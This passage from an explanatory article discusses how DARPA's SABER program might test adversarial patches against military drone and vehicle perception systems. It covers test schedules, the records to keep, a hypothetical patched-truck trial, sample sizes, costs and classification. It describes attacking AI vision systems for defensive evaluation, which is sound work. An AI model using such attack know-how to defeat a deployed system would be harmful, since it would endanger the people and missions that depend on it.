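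The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for each exercise and two for wrapping up. If the 24 months began with the February awards, the ground vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, with experiments in June, August, November and February. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. On that schedule, two experiments should have taken place by October 2026, but DARPA doesn't appear to have published results or confirmed the dates.

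### What a system test should record

A mission success rate shows whether an attack worked, but not how. To find out, testers need records from each stage of the system, timestamped using a common clock, and the same records from runs without an attack.

| Record | Unattacked baseline | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detector output for every frame, with time and distance | Same route and light, plain vehicle | Whether the attack adds misses, whether they cluster, and whether they come when they matter |
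| Start, loss, identity and estimated velocity of each track | Normal track losses and identity changes | Whether the tracker absorbs the errors or prolongs them |
| Each sensor's detections before fusion | Normal rate of disagreement | Whether a second sensor had the right answer |
| What the operator saw and decided, and how quickly | The same operators on ordinary runs | Whether people catch the error, and how often they reject correct results |
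| Mission outcome, including collisions and wrong targets | Normal success and accident rates | Whether the attack changes what the system does |

Suppose a drone makes 40 flights against a plain truck and 40 against a patched one, and testers get these results.

| | Plain truck | Patched truck |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the camera's detector misses the truck | 12% | 60% |
| Flights in which the drone loses the track | 4 | 24 |
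| Of those, flights in which the thermal camera still detects the truck | 3 | 18 |
| Of those that lose the track, flights in which the operator restores it | 2 | 6 |
| Failed missions | 2 | 18 |

The success rate falls from 95 to 55 percent, so P is 0.58. The thermal camera still detected the truck in at least 12 of the 18 failed missions. Developers who looked only at P might retrain the other camera's detector. Changing how the system uses the thermal camera, or how it shows the operator that the sensors disagree, might save more missions and would not depend on the particular pattern.

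A third set of flights should use a truck with an ordinary pattern of the same size and contrast on its roof, to separate the effect of the computed design from the effect of covering the roof.

The operators shouldn't know which runs include an attack, but that will be difficult during a week that everyone knows is for attacking the system. Mixing in many ordinary runs would help, and would also show whether suspicious operators start rejecting correct detections.

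### Cheap model tests and expensive field tests

The striped-truck test would need 32 flights of each kind to detect a fall from 90 to 60 percent, or about nine flights a day for a week. Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent would take about 200 flights of each kind, or 57 a day over the same week. Testing each additional pattern, sensor setting or type of weather would require more flights.

A model test can process an hour of video, or 108,000 frames, without any fieldwork. The frames aren't independent, so they provide much less evidence than 108,000 independent trials would. But a developer can change one setting, rerun the same video and see how the results differ. Armory also lets other researchers repeat the test. Field tests are harder to repeat exactly because the light and wind change between flights.

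The three known SABER contracts total about $12.6 million for eight experiments, or about $1.6 million per experiment. This is a rough guide, because the contracts also pay for developing the attacks, and DARPA has other costs, such as the government team that runs the exercises.

Testers can get more from each flight by recording the raw sensor data and replaying it through different detectors, trackers and fusion rules. This works well for surveillance from a fixed flight path. It doesn't work in a closed loop, where the system's output steers the drone, because a drone that reacted differently would have flown somewhere else and filmed different pictures. A simulator can generate those pictures, as in the stop-sign experiments, but it only approximates real cameras and light. It makes sense to use model tests first to choose the most promising attacks, then replay and simulation to find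 the conditions in which they work, and finally field tests to check those conditions.

Outsiders may never see the results of SABER's field experiments. Participants need at least a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve anything they want to publish. This secrecy is reasonable because a published pattern that works on an American drone would help an enemy. The National Academies add that enemy systems may have similar weaknesses, which is another reason to keep such research classified. But secrecy prevents other researchers from checking how well their model tests predict failures in the field. DARPA could help them by publishing the per-frame success rate and P for each attack, without the pattern or the name of the system.
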